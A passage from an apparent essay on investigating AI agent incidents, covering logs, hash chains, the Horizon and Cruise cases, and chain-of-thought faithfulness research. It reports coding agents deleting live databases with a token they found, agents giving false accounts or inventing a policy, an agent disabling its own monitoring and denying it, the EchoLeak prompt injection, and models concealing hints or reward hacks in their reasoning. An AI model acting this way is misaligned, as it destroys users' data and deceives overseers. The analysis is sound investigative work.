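Duncan's court relied on findings by Larry Baraka, the Dallas judge who heard the witnesses in late 1988. Baraka wrote that he would have found Adams not guilty if he had tried the case without a jury. But innocence was not a ground for a new trial in Texas, and neither judge declared Adams innocent. Duncan's court also did not decide whether Harris had testified in return for leniency, though it noted that burglary and robbery charges against him "disappeared" after the trial. Prosecutors never tried Adams again.

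In this case, the police and prosecutors reconstructed the crime. They questioned the witnesses, ran the lineup, kept the file and decided what the jury would see of it. That file contained the evidence against their version. A developer that writes its own incident report has much the same control over the logs, whether or not it abuses that control.

### What the film added

The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the court had based its ruling largely on new facts from the documentary, but the opinion never mentions the film. Both can be true, because Morris found many of the facts and the court then took them from documents and sworn witnesses.

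He could do so because the district attorney, Henry Wade, let him read the files. Adams's lawyer, Randy Schaffer, remarked bitterly that Wade's office would give its file to a film-maker but not to a defence attorney. Singer reports that Schaffer called the file the linchpin of the case. (Singer is not quite an outsider, since the film's credits list a Mark Singer among its "additional interlocutors".)

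| Question | What the film shows | Documents and sworn testimony | Appeals court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Emily Miller pick out Adams? | She says she failed and a policeman corrected her | She admitted it in court | She did not, and her trial testimony was false |
| How did she first describe the driver? | The film interviews her about what she saw | Her written statement of 3 December 1976 | The state knowingly hid the statement |
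| Where was Turko during the shooting? | The thrown milkshake suggests the patrol car | The police diagram | No ruling |
| Who shot Wood? | Harris all but confesses | Harris testified that he was alone in the car | No ruling |

None of the court's findings rested on the re-enactments. They helped a wide audience see where the witnesses contradicted each other, and more than 15,000 people had signed petitions for Adams's release by the end of 1988. The petitions may have put pressure on officials in Dallas, but they aren't evidence about the murder.

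The interviews became evidence, but they did not help Adams at first. His lawyers gave the unedited footage to a federal magistrate, John Tolle, in December 1986, before Morris had finished the film. In 1988 Tolle recommended rejecting the case and wrote that nothing in the tapes had any bearing on it. Then it emerged that he had once defended Mulder and Wade against a lawsuit by one of Adams's trial lawyers. Tolle withdrew his recommendation, and Adams had to start again in a state court.

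Emily Miller accused Morris of telling her that it was just a movie and that he would remember anything she forgot. Morris offered to play the whole interview for any reporter. This was a good response because the finished film could not have settled the matter. Viewers of an edited interview can't tell what the director said to get an answer or what he cut.

The tapes also contradicted a detective, Gus Rose, who testified that Adams had never denied the murder. Schaffer read Rose a line from Rose's taped interview, in which he recalled that Adams "almost overacted his innocence".

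### Style, omissions and a lawsuit

Critics have mostly objected to how the film steers its viewers. Sawhill (2018), in *“The Thin Blue Line,” directed by Errol Morris*, complains that Morris "gussies the film up" with re-enactments, and notes that he films nearly everyone in blue light or against blue walls. Criterion's *The Thin Blue Line* describes a colour code of white for the innocent Adams and orange for Harris. Some of this may be accidental, since Texas dresses its prisoners in white, but the music is deliberate. Philip Glass's score plays under many of the interviews and influences how viewers feel about a statement before they have had time to judge it. Slant Magazine's *The Conversations*, which admires Morris as a master storyteller, argues that in all his films he paradoxically seems objective because he stays out of the picture, even though he is active in every frame.

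Morris also chooses when viewers learn things. Harris tells his side of the story for much of the film before he lifts his hands to scratch his head and the audience sees that he is wearing handcuffs. Until then he could be any pleasant young man. Viewers learn very little about Adams. Williams cites other critics who object that Morris never asks in the film what Adams was doing at a drive-in with a sixteen-year-old. She thinks Morris left out details about Adams on purpose, to show how convenient a scapegoat he was. That may work in a film, but an investigator should have asked about the drive-in, even if the answer was unremarkable.

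By 1988 Morris had taken a side. He and his distributor openly hoped the film would get Adams out of prison, as the Los Angeles Times' *‘Thin Blue Line’* reported. When a Dallas journalist reminded him that every story has two sides, he replied, "Yeah, the truth and falsehood." He had come to believe in Adams's innocence by investigating, so his belief doesn't count against the evidence he found, but it is a reason to check how he presented it. *The Thin Blue Line and the Ambiguous Truth* advises viewers not to accept either his version or the prosecution's blindly. Viewers don't have to rely on Morris's word, because the memorandum, the phone bill and Miller's first statement exist independently of him.

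Adams fell out with Morris within months of his release. He had signed a contract in prison that gave Morris the exclusive rights to his story and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Thin Blue Line’ in a Different Court*, set Adams's payment at $10 for a documentary and $60,000 for a dramatic feature film. Schaffer argued that *The Thin Blue Line* was a dramatic film. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences had taken a similar view when it refused to consider the film for an Oscar, partly because of the re-enactments. Adams sued. He said he wanted control of his story, not money, and Morris said he was hurt. They later settled out of court.

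The quarrel doesn't affect the evidence about the murder. But Morris recalled that Adams had at first turned down payment because he feared that money would taint evidence he needed for his release.

### Hard to find, but not relative

Williams argues that documentaries like *The Thin Blue Line* offer truths that are "relative and contingent", but she denies that the film retreats into "a Rashomon universe of undecidabilities". Criterion still argues that this kind of language concedes too much, because Adams's innocence is neither provisional nor subjective.

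Morris agrees with Criterion. "There is a world out there in which things happen or don't happen," he told his lecture audience. Either Adams shot Wood or he didn't, and Morris says that believing there was an answer kept him going for three years. He is critical of people who enjoy ambiguity and use it as an excuse not to investigate. He is equally critical of the idea that a handheld camera and natural light make a documentary truthful, which he compares to trusting a sentence because of its typeface.

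Williams's phrase does fit what people could know about the murder. Their knowledge depended on which papers had survived and on whether Wade would let a stranger read them. If Wade had refused, Adams would still have been innocent, but he might well have died in prison.

Morris thinks people can usually find out the truth but often have an interest in avoiding it, and he includes himself. One of his earlier films features a couple in Florida who believe their jar of sand from New Mexico is growing. He used to show the clip in lectures as an example of self-deception. Then a man in the audience told him the sand was probably gypsum, which is very sensitive to humidity, and that in Florida it might really have grown. Morris says he still doesn't know which of them was fooling himself.

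## What logs show and what they miss

Emily Miller's account of the driver who shot Robert Wood changed between her first police statement and Adams's trial. A log entry keeps its original wording, and it doesn't depend on anyone's memory because the machine writes it within moments of the event, usually before anyone knows there will be a dispute.

Logs can also record times more exactly than people remember them. If the furniture retailer's office manager remembers typing the stop order "around twenty to ten", that doesn't help much when all the deletions took place within a few minutes. A log could time the order and each deletion to the second.

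Machines usually work properly, and few reports would ever appear if each one had to prove this again. For this practical reason too, a reasonable writer might start from the log and turn to people only where it has gaps.

Checking a developer's account against the log works if the log is reliable. The British Post Office treated the records of its accounting system, Horizon, as reliable, and hundreds of innocent people were convicted of crimes.

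### Five questions to ask of a log

Coverage is the share of the relevant events that a log recorded. A web browser agent's log may consist of snapshots of the pages it visited. Ezell and colleagues point out that such a log may not show whether the user or the agent agreed to a site's data collection policy in an earlier session. Someone who finds no consent in the snapshots therefore can't conclude that nobody consented. A missing entry is stronger evidence that an event didn't happen when the system would probably have recorded it.

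A log has integrity if it is unchanged since the machine wrote it. Tampering can compromise that integrity, but so can a software bug, without anyone intending it. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* refers to a cover-up inside the courts service of England and Wales, where a software bug made evidence vanish, overwrote it or made it appear lost.

Custody concerns who has held a record since it was made, and who could have changed or withheld it. *Primary Response*, a handbook chapter on gathering evidence after accidents, reports several incidents in which nobody switched off an older flight recorder after landing. These recorders used a loop of tape, so they recorded empty data over the critical part of the flight. An investigator would want to know who was in charge of the aircraft during those hours, even if that person only forgot to turn the recorder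 off.

Reports rarely print a whole log, so it matters who chose the excerpt. Suppose the stop order arrived at 21:40 and the developer prints the entries from 21:41 onwards. Every line would be authentic, but the agent would appear to be doing what its user had asked. The retailer should ask how many lines the developer left out and what rule it used to select them.

The last question is who interprets the log entries. If the log contains the line "message received 21:40:07", the developer's engineer may say that the server accepted the message but never passed it to the agent. That could well be true, but it is testimony from an interested party, and the report should attribute it. A technical manual written before the incident would be better evidence of what "received" means.

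Agent transcripts need the same checks, since they can have gaps or later edits like any other log.

### Which records reveal which causes

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built and trained the agent. Contextual factors come from the task and from the tools and information available to the agent. Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose sensibly or carry out an action properly. They use "cognitive" for observable flaws in the agent's behaviour, without assuming that the agent has a humanlike mind.

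To tell these causes apart, investigators need three categories of information: activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. The paper matches the items in each category to the causes they can help identify.

| Category | Items | Causes they can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | The developer's standing instructions; logs of the code that connects the model to its tools | System factors |
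| Activity logs | The user's requests; web pages and other outside information | Contextual factors |
| Activity logs | The model's reasoning, answers and actions; times and identifiers | All three |
| System documentation and access | Technical documents, records of changes, the system's code | System factors |
| System documentation and access | Exact version and settings; access to the model itself | All three, mainly by rebuilding the incident |
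| Tool information | Versions, permissions, stored data, errors | Contextual factors |

Activity logs provide the broadest record, but they often show a failure without its cause. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Anyone could see the flattery in the conversations, but the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial. Conversation transcripts would not show those changes, so an investigator would need the developer's record of them.

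Tools can mislead in another way. If the retailer's customer database treated two people with the same surname and postcode as one, the furniture agent could send a sensible command and still delete the wrong customer's record. The transcript would contain the command, but the explanation for the mistake would be in the database's manual.

The paper's case study shows how little information outsiders may have. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data to an attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public notices whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden commands for a user's request or had recognised them and complied anyway. They would want the email, the prompts that followed it and the model's written reasoning.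 They would also want the documentation of the repair, because outsiders need it to judge whether the repair was adequate.

Because such files are full of other people's correspondence, the paper recommends that developers put redacted logs in the incident report and keep complete ones for investigators who ask for them. This is sensible, but the developer still decides what to redact in the version most people will read.

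### What even a complete log leaves out

Even a perfect log of what the furniture agent did that evening would not show why it carried on after the stop order. The chain of thought might help, though it isn't always reliable. People's intentions are no easier to read from a log, because an engineer deleting an old folder types the same command whether they want to save space or destroy evidence.

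People also give instructions and make decisions in conversations that aren't logged. The manager's boss may have phoned to demand a shorter customer list by morning, which would explain a careless request to the agent. Someone at the developer may have decided in a meeting to launch the product before the stop button worked reliably. Investigators have to learn about these conversations from interviews, emails and minutes.

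Logs also omit events that nobody chose to record. Engineers decide what a system logs long before an incident, often with debugging or billing in mind, and they weigh the cost of storage and the privacy of users. A system might record each message that the agent accepts but none that it discards. These choices weaken the argument that logs are impartial because they predate the dispute. The entries do predate it, but the company that designed the log could foresee some of the complaints it might face.

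### Making later changes detectable

Engineers can make it hard to alter a log without anyone noticing. They usually use a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find a second text that gives the same string.

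In a hash chain, the machine calculates a hash for each log entry from the entry's text and the previous hash together. If e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the entries and H is the hash function, then:

h₁ = H(e₁)

h₂ = H(h₁, e₂)

h₃ = H(h₂, e₃)

Suppose e₂ is the stop order and someone at the developer deletes it the next day. The hash of e₃ depended on h₂, so it no longer matches the log, and neither do the later hashes.

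Even with the chain, a determined insider can alter an entry and recalculate all the later hashes in seconds, making the log look consistent. The latest hash should therefore also go to someone outside. If the developer's server emails it to the retailer at ten o'clock every night, any later change to the earlier entries will produce a hash that differs from the one in the retailer's inbox. The retailer learns nothing about the log's contents from the hash, but can check the full log against it later. Everyone has to receive the same hash, or the developer could keep one version of the log for the retailer and another for a regulator.

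Someone who removed the stop order at a quarter to ten and recalculated the chain would still escape notice, because the outside copy doesn't yet exist. The method also can't restore a deleted entry. If the first entry was false when the machine wrote it, the chain will protect it as well as it would a true one. An event that the system never recorded has no entry to protect. A hash chain can show that nobody altered the log after ten o'clock, but not that the log is right.

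### The Horizon scandal

The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Sub-postmasters, self-employed people who often ran a shop on the same premises, managed most of these branches. They and their staff entered every sale, payment and delivery of cash. Horizon used the entries to calculate how much money the branch should have, and the sub-postmaster counted what was there. If the count was below Horizon's figure, the branch had a shortfall, and the Post Office demanded the difference from the sub-postmaster.

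Many subpostmasters covered the shortfalls from their savings. Others signed accounts they knew didn't balance so that their branches could keep trading, which left them open to a charge of false accounting. When they blamed the computer, the Post Office generally treated it as an excuse. It investigated the cases itself and often prosecuted them too, as English law allows.

In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, of stealing about £74,000. She went to prison while pregnant. Her lawyers had argued that Horizon could be at fault and that they hadn't received enough data to test it.

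Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* reports more than 900 wrongful prosecutions. The Post Office brought roughly 700 of them, and other prosecutors brought the rest. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) reports bankruptcies, broken families, homelessness and at least seven suicides. The public inquiry has said there may have been 13 or more suicides.

A group of 555 claimants led by Alan Bates, a former sub-postmaster, took the Post Office to the High Court. Bentham's Gaze's *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* summarises the judgment of December 2019, in which Mr Justice Fraser found that software errors could cause shortfalls in branch accounts and had done so many times. He also found that the early version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". Fujitsu staff could change a branch's records from a distance without the sub-postmaster's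 knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied.

One of the bugs was discovered in 2015 at Dalmellington in Scotland. A clerk tried to record a transfer of £8,000, the screen froze, and she pressed the key several times. Horizon recorded four transfers, so the accounts were £24,000 out. A hash chain would not have helped her, because the three extra transfers were already false when Horizon recorded them.

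Horizon does badly on most of the five questions. Fujitsu's remote access undermined the integrity of the data, and the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled the detailed data and how much of it the defence saw. The worst failure was in how the Post Office interpreted shortfalls. A shortfall meant that Horizon's figure for the cash in a branch was higher than the amount there. The Post Office inferred that money had gone missing, and then that the sub-postmaster had stolen it, but each inference needed its own evidence.

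The Post Office resisted handing over Fujitsu's log of known errors in Horizon, but the log helped persuade Fraser that the faults were real. The sub-postmasters' case therefore didn't rest only on their memory against Horizon's records. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the error log was system documentation, and it showed why the activity log was wrong.

The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports delays in reviewing about 100 other prosecutions, which the Department for Work and Pensions had brought for benefit fraud with the Post Office's help. Branches had also used an earlier accounting program called Capture, which ran from floppy disks. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims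 and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Beamish told the House of Lords in March 2026 that the first Capture case was going to the Court of Appeal and that the Post Office was opposing it. He said the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money defending Horizon.

### The presumption that computers work

English courts used to be stricter about computer evidence. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 allowed a computer's document as evidence only if someone showed that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section without replacing it, and Parliament did so. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that courts have presumed since 2000 that a computer was working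 correctly. If the other side can show that the software may have been faulty, whoever relies on the evidence must prove that it was working.

A presumption determines who has to prove what. Green (2023), in *Computer says guilty*, argues that a presumption leads to miscarriages of justice if what it presumes is unrealistic or if it can't realistically be rebutted. Sub-postmasters could not realistically rebut the presumption because they needed evidence of faults in Horizon, and the best evidence was in the files of the companies on the other side.

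The ministry asked the public for evidence on the subject between January and April 2025. In September 2026, its web page still listed a summary of the responses as coming "in due course". In February 2026, according to Parallel Parliament, some members of the House of Lords proposed requiring prosecutors to offer a reasonable demonstration that their hardware and software were reliable. In March, Baroness Chakrabarti moved an amendment to abolish the presumption. Courts could then have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable.

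Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the sub-postmasters, supported the change. According to Parallel Parliament, he cited a letter from the minister, Baroness Levitt, about other countries. In France a party must show that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and in Germany a system must meet formal test protocols before a court can rely on its output. Arbuthnot observed that criminal justice had not stopped working there. But he understood that Levitt preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts run cases. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment.

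The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee discussed a draft on 1 May. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) mention the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked. The committee approved the draft for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. The draft concerned Part 20 of the rules, on hearsay. According to its title in the committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026), it would encourage compliance with existing conditions for admitting evidence, which is much less than abolishing the presumption. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), which the committee made on 29 June and which have mostly been in force since 5 October, do not change Part 20.

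The committee's worry is serious because nearly every prosecution now involves a computer. Baroness Kidron used the same fact to argue the other side. In remarks that Parallel Parliament reprints, she asked how computer evidence can remain "above the law" if it is so pervasive, and how someone could contest a glitch without access to the system that produced it. A rule that gave defendants such access when they raised a specific doubt would meet the committee's concern and hers better than requiring proof in every case or in none.

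The ministry suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and excluding what a device only records, such as text messages. An AI agent's transcript would contain both kinds of evidence. The user's order to stop is a recorded message, but software generated the agent's statement that it has removed only duplicates.

### Benavides v. Tesla

Horizon's records existed and were wrong. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the company said it did not have a record that turned out to exist.

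In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which steers the car and controls its speed. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went straight through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died. Her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, survived with severe injuries.

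Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla and asked for the data the car had recorded around the time of the crash. Tesla said it didn't have the data. The Washington Post later reported that a forensic specialist working for the plaintiffs, a hacker known as greentheonly, recovered it from a copy of the contents of the car's Autopilot computer. The car had sent the file to Tesla's servers within minutes of the crash and then deleted its own copy. Tesla later found the file on its servers. Its lawyer conceded that the company had been clumsy but denied that it had deliberately hidden anything.

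Tesla's statement that it had no data was testimony about a log. The plaintiffs could test it only because the car's computer still held traces that Tesla did not control, which served as an unplanned outside copy. The furniture retailer has no such copy, since its agent ran entirely on the developer's machines.

Both sides used the data to support their case. The plaintiffs argued that the car had detected what was ahead and failed to warn McGee in time. Tesla pointed out that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed, and argued that he alone was to blame.

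On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. It set compensation at $129 million, with Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. The jury was judging Autopilot and Tesla's warnings to drivers, so the verdict doesn't establish whether Tesla hid the file or just failed to look for it properly. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, which left Tesla to take its case to the federal appeals court in Atlanta.

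## What developers, users and AI systems say happened

People inside a company usually know the most about an incident and have the most to lose from a full account of it. When Tesla told the Benavides family that it had no crash data, outsiders couldn't tell whether the company was hiding the file or had searched badly. Outsiders know more about Cruise, a robotaxi company about 79% owned by General Motors (GM), because a law firm read its internal messages and Cruise published the firm's findings. Readers can compare, almost hour by hour, what Cruise employees knew with what they told other people.

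### The Cruise collision

At about 9:30 pm on 2 October 2023, a Nissan hit a woman on a pedestrian crossing in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Nissan drove off. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its software did not detect that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

The first news stories blamed Cruise alone. The fire department's news release described a woman pinned beneath an autonomous vehicle and left out the Nissan. Within minutes Cruise had a 14-second video from its car that showed the Nissan hitting her first, and one senior executive complained that the company was afraid of releasing "an exonerating video". Cruise then shared its screen with journalists to show them a slowed-down version that stopped just before the Cruise car reached the woman.

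Shortly after midnight, Cruise's press team drafted a statement for reporters saying the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". The law firm Quinn Emanuel concluded that the team didn't yet know this was wrong. Its review, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, describes how staff found out. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood, but nobody at Cruise's offices opened the database holding the photographs until after five in the morning. At 3:45 an engineer told colleagues in the company's emergency chat channel that the car had moved with the woman beneath it. At 6:28 staff received a link to a 45-second video with nine camera views, one of which showed the dragging.

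More than 100 Cruise employees had heard about the dragging before the company briefed officials later that day. Cruise planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", assuming officials would ask about anything they wanted to know. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that some of the staff giving the briefings learned of the dragging only while watching the video with the regulators. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging aloud in their first meetings with the regulators.

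One of these regulators was the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency. The part of the video that showed the dragging didn't play in its meeting. That afternoon Cruise sent NHTSA a written report that left the dragging out, though it also sent a copy of the video that showed it that day. Another written report, ten days after the accident, still didn't mention the dragging.

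California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October. The DMV said that Cruise had played it a video without the dragging, and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Many of the Cruise employees who attended the briefings said they had played the full video. Cruise's forensic examination could not establish which video the DMV saw. Quinn Emanuel sided with the employees on the balance of the evidence, but had not interviewed anyone at the DMV.

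Cruise and GM had hired Quinn Emanuel the day after the suspension. The lawyers collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. They blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and criticised a "passive, nontransparent approach" to disclosure (Fortune, 2024). But they said the evidence so far did not establish that anyone at Cruise had meant to mislead the regulators.

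In November 2024 Cruise resolved a criminal charge on terms that are hard to reconcile with this. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, and prosecutors can still pursue the charge if the company breaks the terms within three years.

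The two conclusions differ in scope, since the charge concerned a written report to NHTSA and Quinn Emanuel was judging the company's dealings with all its regulators. Some facts support the innocent reading. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours, and its employees said they had discussed the dragging openly with the city's police, fire and transport departments. A company may also accept a charge to avoid a trial, which limits what an admission proves. Even so, the question of intent mattered a great deal to Quinn Emanuel's clients, and the firm gave the answer that was better for them. Its timeline deserves more trust than its judgment of intent because the timeline rests largely on messages whose times and wording the employees could not revise for the lawyers.

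### Lies, omissions and misleading truths

The line about the "complete stop" was false, but the people who drafted it were not lying if they believed it. Anyone who repeated it after reading the engineer's message would have been lying.

Some of the messages look worse without their times. At 1:12 in the morning Prashanthi Raman, a vice-president, asked a colleague for a video of the Nissan's impact and the woman landing in front of the car, "and then cut it there". The engineer's message came two and a half hours later, and the 14-second video that Raman wanted shortened didn't show the dragging, although her request sounds like an instruction to hide it.

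An omission leaves out something the listener needs. How serious it is depends partly on what the speaker had a duty to tell. NHTSA required the report to describe events before, during and after the crash. Cruise left out the dragging, which made the whole report inaccurate even if every sentence in it was true. Cruise's leaders thought they had less of a duty to inform the press than to inform regulators. Legally they may have been right, but people who relied on the press were misled about how badly the car had behaved.

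A true statement misleads when the speaker can expect the listener to draw a false conclusion from it. The Nissan did hit the woman first, and the video that journalists saw was genuine. But anyone who saw only that video would reasonably have concluded that the Cruise car's part in the accident lasted only a moment. A log excerpt can mislead in the same way if the developer chooses where it ends.

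A description can also contain a judgment. When Cruise announced the release of the review, it wrote that its car had "unavoidably" struck the woman. Engineers would have to determine whether the car could have avoided her, and a report that used the word would need to attribute it to Cruise or support it with evidence.

Saying that a company lied is harder than saying that a person did, because one employee may know the fact while another makes the statement. The Texas court that freed Randall Adams treated the prosecutor as knowing what a police officer knew. Investigators could usefully apply the same rule to developers, so that a company can't protect itself by keeping its spokespeople ignorant.

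### The PocketOS deletion

Users generally see the effect of an incident but not its cause. Jer Crane runs PocketOS, a small company that provides booking and payment software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's live database. The agent was part of Cursor, a programming tool, and was using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model.

Crane gave his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing routine work in a test version of the software when it had a problem with its login details. It looked for an API token, a kind of password that programs use, and found one in an unrelated file. It used the token to tell Railway, the company hosting the database, to delete a storage volume. The deletion took nine seconds. Crane believed that the backups were gone too, because Railway kept them in the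 same volume, and that his newest usable copy was three months old. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from his customers, who had no record of who they were. He spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

On 27 April Railway's chief executive told Crane that the company had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) that the recovery was apparently complete. Railway published its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

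| Question | Crane, for PocketOS | Abdelwahab, for Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Did one command delete the live database? | Yes | Yes |
| Was there any delay or chance to undo it? | No | Not by the route the agent took, though Railway's website allowed 48 hours |
| Could the token have had less power? | No, every token had full power | Yes, but Railway didn't make the choice obvious |
| What happened to the backups? | The deletion destroyed them | They looked unavailable, and Railway also kept copies elsewhere |
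| Did PocketOS lose its data? | Yes, about three months of it | No, Railway recovered all of it |

Crane was right about what he could see, but he was mistaken about the backups. His mistake was reasonable, because Railway's documentation warned that "wiping a volume deletes all backups" and its website no longer showed any. Railway had better information, but more than 30 hours after the deletion it still hadn't told him whether it could restore the data.

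Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about tokens partly because they mean different things by a limit. Crane wrote that every token was "effectively root", meaning that it could do anything. He overstated his case, since Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, including one for a single project. But Crane's complaint is still partly right, because he had wanted a token that could only manage web addresses, and the narrower tokens restrict which projects a program can reach, not what it can do there. The exception is a login system for outside apps, which allows more detailed permissions.

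An earlier post by Abdelwahab includes sample code for delaying the deletion of a volume. It supports Railway's claim that it had such a delay before the incident, and is useful evidence because it predates the dispute. The post doesn't show which commands the delay covered.

Both men had interests to protect. Crane had already contacted lawyers, and he blamed Cursor and Railway at length but said little about his own company's decision to rely on Railway for its recent backups. Abdelwahab admitted several faults in Railway's product, and those admissions are fairly believable because they went against his interests. But he also used the post to recommend Railway's other tools, including one that he wrote made it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". He also wrote that the agent had thought deletion was a reasonable step towards fixing something else. Railway would have received only the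 command, so he presumably got that explanation from Crane.

Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by the time it reported the recovery. Crane quoted Cursor's documentation, which described "Destructive Guardrails" that could stop commands from damaging live systems. The quotation shows what Cursor advertised, but not whether the guardrails were switched on in Crane's setup or, if they were, why they failed. An incident report should state that Cursor gave no account, and should not treat its critic's quotations as one.

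A user's early account can persist in later entries in public databases. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry dated the day of the recovery, lists "significant data loss" as fact. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* attributes the deletion to reports and says Railway helped recover the data.

### Explanations after the event

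A language model generates each piece of text from the text that precedes it. When a user asks an agent why it did something, that text usually includes the commands it ran and any reasoning it wrote down, so the agent can describe what it did by reading the transcript. But the transcript doesn't include the calculations inside the model that produced each command. The agent has to infer a plausible reason, much as an outside reader would, and it will state that reason in the first person. If the software has shortened the conversation in the meantime, the agent has even less information to work from.

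In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's AI agent when it deleted his live database. According to Fortune (2025), the agent told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data himself. He thought the agent had either made up the answer or not known which recovery options it had.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, called it "unacceptable" and announced that Replit would separate test databases from live ones. His statement supports Lemkin's account of the damage but doesn't explain the agent's answer about the rollback. An investigator could learn from the case without knowing whether the agent "lied", because Lemkin was able to test the answer and found it was wrong when he tried the rollback.

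AI systems can also invent reasons for events they had no part in. Some Cursor users were being logged out when they switched devices, and a support agent called "Sam" told them by email that a new login policy was responsible. Fortune reported that "Sam" was an AI system and that there was no such policy. Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell publicly corrected the answer. The explanation had sounded ordinary, and a customer could hardly have disproved it without the company's help.

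An AI system's denials also need checking. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring during a task and then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### Experiments on stated reasoning

A chain of thought should be better evidence than an answer given afterward, because the model writes it before it acts. Researchers call stated reasoning faithful if it reflects what drove the answer. They can't observe a model's reasons directly, so they often change one thing in the question and check whether the model mentions the change.

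*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether models acknowledge what influenced their answers. The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. If a model changed its answer to the one in the hint, the hint had very probably influenced it. The researchers then checked whether the model's chain of thought acknowledged the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. When the hint was information the model had supposedly obtained without authorisation, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

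In another part of the study, the researchers trained a model in settings where it could earn a high score by following a hint to a wrong answer. The model learned to do this in more than 99% of cases. In most of the settings, it mentioned the trick in under 2% of its chains of thought.

These models are old by now, and a model can answer a multiple-choice question without much written reasoning. An agent planning a long task may need to write down more of its plan. But the written reasoning of newer models is not necessarily more informative. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said that the chain of thought revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour in its evaluations of its Astra model. OpenAI had little reason to invent this weakness in its own product.

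The results mean that an investigator can conclude little when a chain of thought doesn't mention an influence, because a model may leave out even a decisive influence three times in four. The furniture agent may therefore have received a stop order even if its reasoning never mentions one.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, traced the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of steps approximated the answer while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model afterwards how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That method also gives the correct answer, but the model had not used it.

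Models may have some access to their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model while it was running and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. That is more often than a model with no such access should manage, but still far too unreliable to settle a dispute about why an agent deleted a database.

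### Why a confession proves little

Crane's agent wrote a confession that listed rules it had broken. It wrote "I guessed instead of verifying" and said it had decided on its own to delete the volume when it should have asked him first. Crane presented this as "the agent on the record, in writing".

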